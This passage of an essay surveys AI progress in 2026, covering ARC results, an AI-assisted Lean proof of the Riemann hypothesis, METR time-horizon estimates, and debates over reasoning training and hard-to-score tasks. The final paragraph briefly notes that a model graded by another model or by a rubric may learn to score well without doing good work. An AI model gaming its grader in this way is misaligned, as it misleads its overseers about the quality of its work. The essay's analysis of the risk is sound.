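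Longer thinking made a large difference on the standard setup and almost none on the adapted one. Much of the thinking on the standard setup seems to have gone into rediscovering what the model had already worked out. Human players keep their memories, so the adapted setup is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, but it is unfair for comparing models. Constantin notes that many reports, including one from her own outlet, compared Astra's 99.9% on the adapted setup with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

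So some of the model's apparent lack of intelligence was a lack of memory, which OpenAI supplied with ordinary software. With that memory, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is the best evidence yet against the claim that models need more practice than people to learn something new. But it only covers learning within a single game, and Astra had far more prior training than any person, which counts against Astra under Chollet's definition of intelligence.

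To solve the games, Astra wrote notes that described each one as a set of logical rules, in a shorthand it had made up. The notes recorded, for example, the length of each moving part and which control operated it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "extraordinarily vindicating" but doubts that the ability is robust. The symbols in the notes give his argument some support, but Astra writes them as ordinary tokens, so a language model could produce a symbolic world model without a separate symbolic component.

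### The mathematics of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If so, the primes are distributed about as regularly as possible. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him "near the finish line".

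The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Trusting it therefore doesn't require anyone to follow the argument. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day after four checks:

- The statement is the one in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, which experts had examined before.
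- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves that statement and no other.
- Several independent checking programs accepted the proof, including two that come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports 175,187 code files, all of which compiled without errors. One of the independent checkers finished checking the whole proof in 28 minutes.

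*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, some by AI alone and others by people with heavy help from AI. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. Results across this many problems are less likely than a single proof to reflect a lucky fit between one problem and one method.

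djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples. To disprove a claim about all numbers, it is enough to find one number for which it fails, and a fast computer can sometimes do that by searching. To prove such a claim takes an argument that covers every case. If AI were only searching faster, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of its results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems they made up a fifth, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

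*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found almost the same share of counterexamples in a different set of results. In October OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems, and 78 of the results (21%) were counterexamples. The model had tried about 4,000 problems. It made progress on roughly one in eleven and fully solved 63% of those. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers and repaired 14 others. One result excluded zeros of the zeta function from a quarter of the region where they might have been, six weeks before the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

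The mathematician Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that a trick from his own work had turned up in two of the model's solutions, on problems that "could not be farther apart". He called them "deeply creative". The proof about the zeta function introduced a new technique, but its stated main contribution was making two existing methods compatible. These examples suggest that the model is extremely good at connecting known ideas, which is also how most human mathematics works. The 2026 results give little indication of whether AI could found a new branch of mathematics.

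### METR's time horizons

Progress on long software tasks has been nearly as fast. METR, the nonprofit that examined Anthropic's internal data, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half of the time. METR gives people and models the same tasks and fits a curve to the models' success rates. A simple version is

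**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)**

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If β is 1, the model reaches 80% only on tasks a quarter as long.

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The doubling time has been getting shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

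The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including attempts that people gave up on. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an extreme case from the old set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on that set, but the range was 5 to 66 hours because too few tasks were still hard enough for it.

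Fithian (2026) reports in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, so time horizons could rise from 2 to 30 minutes with little real improvement in the models. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the time people need. The growth since March 2025 started from about an hour, so this effect doesn't inflate it.

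### Was reasoning training the missing breakthrough?

For years before reasoning training, critics said that scaling would not be enough. The results since then can be read as showing that the critics were right and that OpenAI found what was missing. Chollet took this view of o3 in December 2024, writing, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results."

DeepSeek's figures support him because they separate the effect of the method from the effect of more computing. Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours, or 3.6% of what DeepSeek had used on V3. According to the scaling law, with the exponent of 0.063 used earlier, 3.6% more pretraining would have cut the excess loss by about 0.2%. Reasoning training raised AIME accuracy by 55 percentage points. Loss and accuracy are different measures, but no plausible conversion between them would make a 0.2% cut in excess loss equivalent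 to a 55-point gain in accuracy.

The other reading is that developers spent more compute on the same kind of network. R1-Zero is a transformer like its predecessors, and reinforcement learning is decades old. But pretrained models had become good enough to solve hard problems occasionally, which the method requires. When DeepSeek gave similar training to a smaller pretrained model with 32 billion parameters, it reached only 47% on AIME.

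Other evidence suggests that models partly had this ability before reasoning training. In 2024 Greenblatt had GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, write about 8,000 short programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. He kept the programs that worked on the example pairs and solved 50% of a public set of puzzles. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that pretrained models given hundreds of attempts per problem solved at least as many problems as their reasoning-trained versions. On that view, reasoning training makes a model reliably solve problems it could already solve by luck. NVIDIA researchers replied in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training also produces solutions the original model never finds in any number of attempts.

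Later gains also took much more compute. OpenAI said it had used about ten times as much training compute for o3 as for its first reasoning model, o1. xAI said that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 took about as much compute as pretraining. Greenblatt observed in August 2025 that such increases had brought "no very large jumps", but such jumps came in the following year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" for Astra, but nobody outside the company knows how it divided the compute among them.

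Almost all the computing behind these proofs went into training the models rather than using them. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. An earlier batch of ten results cost about $2,000 in total, according to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Assuming the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, 20 million tokens take 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 at full speed could do in a little over an hour. A frontier training run takes 25 million times as much computing.

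Reasoning training meets the definition of a breakthrough used here, since no usable version existed when people first said scaled-up language models lacked something. Progress on ARC-AGI clearly depended on it. It also took little compute to add to a network that had already taken millions of GPU-hours to train, and would have been useless without such a network. AlexNet was similar, in that old methods became valuable once the hardware could support them. Sutskever and LeCun are asking for something else, though. Both made their arguments when reasoning models were already in wide use, and neither thinks these models supply what is missing.

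### Tasks without an answer key

A program can check the answers to ARC puzzles, Lean proofs and coding tasks, so developers can generate unlimited practice and score it automatically. Critics reply that the successes of 2026 therefore show what happens when feedback is unlimited, and imply little about work in which nobody can quickly tell whether a result is good. Marcus predicted that Astra would do best in fields where answers can be checked this way.

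METR's November report included tasks that are hard to score. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged that none would be useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The same generation of models did better on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, where they usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. Models lag on the hard-to-score tasks, as critics say, but Kinniment and colleagues found that they are improving on those too.

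Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and a similar document from Google to estimate the length of real research tasks that the companies' models can complete with 80% success. Task lengths extrapolated from the same models' benchmark scores were 33 times the estimate for OpenAI and 41 times the estimate for Google. These gaps are too large to dismiss, though part of the difference may come from how the companies chose and timed the tasks. Real research also depends on unwritten local knowledge that models can't yet learn on the job.

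Even in mathematics, only part of the work can be checked. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026), a blogger reports being about 50% more productive with AI, even though AI often does in minutes what used to take hours. The rest of the time goes on choosing which theorems are worth proving, reorganising the argument and understanding it.

However, a lack of scores can't be the whole explanation. When Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method, the models could measure every idea automatically and still fell well short of the human result. Each measurement took hours of GPU time, whereas a reasoning model in training gets its scores almost at once. The time and compute that feedback takes may matter, as well as whether it exists.

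Where no program can check a model's answers, developers can have experts write marking schemes or train a second model to grade the first. The first model may learn to score well without doing good work, and that risk grows as its answers become harder for people to judge. If these methods make models better at designing experiments or weighing arguments, today's networks lacked practice in those skills rather than the capacity for them. The critics' narrower claim will look much stronger than it does now if models go on solving famous conjectures while their judgement barely improves.
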